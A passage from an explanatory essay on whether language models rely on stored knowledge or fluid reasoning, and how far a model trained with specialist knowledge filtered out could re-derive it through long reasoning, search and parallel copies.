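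Accuracy fell most on rare facts. The model's accuracy in naming companies' chief executives dropped by 78%, while its accuracy on common facts, such as countries' largest cities, hardly changed. Specialist knowledge is mostly rare in general text, so it may be especially vulnerable to this kind of edit, though Merullo and colleagues did not test a specialist field.

The edit also left the model able to recall most of the facts it had known, and made it worse at predicting ordinary text. The model's reasoning was modest by current standards, and damage that would keep it from handling a long argument might still leave it able to solve easy logic puzzles. The experiment shows that some reasoning can survive a loss of stored facts, but not that expert performance would.

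### Are models mainly crystallized or increasingly fluid?

Some researchers see language models as mostly crystallized. On this view, training gives a model an enormous stock of patterns and procedures, and the model looks intelligent wherever its training was dense. A person who passed a law exam would probably cope with an unfamiliar office task, but a model's exam score may be a poor guide to its performance outside its training. Supporters can point to the collapse of immediate answers in unfamiliar chess positions and to results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of tasks designed to resist prior knowledge. Leading models scored below 1% on it when it came out in 2026, as Pleiss and colleagues note.

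Others think models are getting better at fluid reasoning. Models that reason at length do much better than the same models answering immediately, including on problems no one has seen before. If training had only added more facts, it would be hard to explain why a model can solve an open mathematical problem or why extra reasoning helps with a random chess position.

The disagreement has practical consequences. If models are mainly crystallized, progress in each field depends on training data from that field, and a model trained without that data should stay weak there. If they are becoming more fluid, models should get better at filling gaps in their knowledge as their reasoning improves.

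One way to measure the two is to count a model's immediate performance as crystallized ability and its improvement from long reasoning as fluid ability. By this standard, GPT-5 had substantial fluid ability even in unfamiliar chess positions. But the improvement also depends on knowledge, just as a tree search depends on the network that guides it. Models learn in training how to check an answer, split a problem into cases or give up on a bad approach, and these methods are stored knowledge too, like the general research skills that psychologists could use outside their speciality.

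Beckmann and Queloz take a middle position that fits the evidence better than either extreme. They argue that a single model contains recited fragments, rules of thumb and compact general mechanisms, which work side by side. To decide whether the model "understands" a task, we then have to find out which mechanisms it uses for that task. The edited model's arithmetic errors illustrate this mix, since a sound general plan depended on a fragile local skill.

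"Mainly crystallized" was a fair description of how language models answered without reasoning, but it describes models that can reason for hours less well. Whether or not the label fits, it doesn't show how such a model would perform without its specialist knowledge. To find out, a developer would have to filter that knowledge from the training data of a model that reasons well, then compare the model on long expert tasks with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data.

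### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Human experts are a poor guide to such a model in several ways, one of which is the breadth of what remains. A surgeon who forgot anatomy could fall back on the related knowledge of one profession, whereas a filtered model still learns from nearly all the other text in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter left over 90% of the documents in place. The model may therefore have more clues to the missing material than any person could, including passing mentions that the filter overlooked.

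People need to recognise good moves partly because they search so slowly. The Swiss masters mentioned about five positions a minute, while the 2026 chess network can make 100,000 searches in under five seconds. A machine can examine many more bad ideas, so it may need less knowledge to reach the same standard, as Newell's curves imply. This advantage is largest in fields like chess and mathematics, where a program can check an idea with little computation.

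A model with a search tool can also look things up during a task and read far more than a person could in the same time. Removing material from its training then deprives it only of what it can't look up, which is much less than everything removed. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the missing information is easy to find online, people can find it without the model, so the model adds little. Neither people nor the model can look up know-how that nobody has written down.

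Long reasoning is also more practical for a machine than for a person. GPT-5 wrote the equivalent of about 50 pages before choosing a single move in an unfamiliar position, which no chess player would do. The three physicists at Livermore needed about three person-years to design their bomb, and few employers would pay for that much work whenever someone lacked a piece of knowledge. A developer can run many copies of a model on the same gap at once. Human studies with a time limit of minutes may therefore badly underestimate how much missing knowledge a model could re-derive.

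Some knowledge has to come from experiments, however much reasoning a model can do. The laser builders could not have worked out which wire to shorten by thinking alone, and a model that can't run a laboratory has to wait for somebody who can. Many models also start each session with no memory of the last one. Unless someone saves their notes or trains them further, they have to work out the same missing knowledge every time, whereas a person who has rebuilt expertise usually keeps it.
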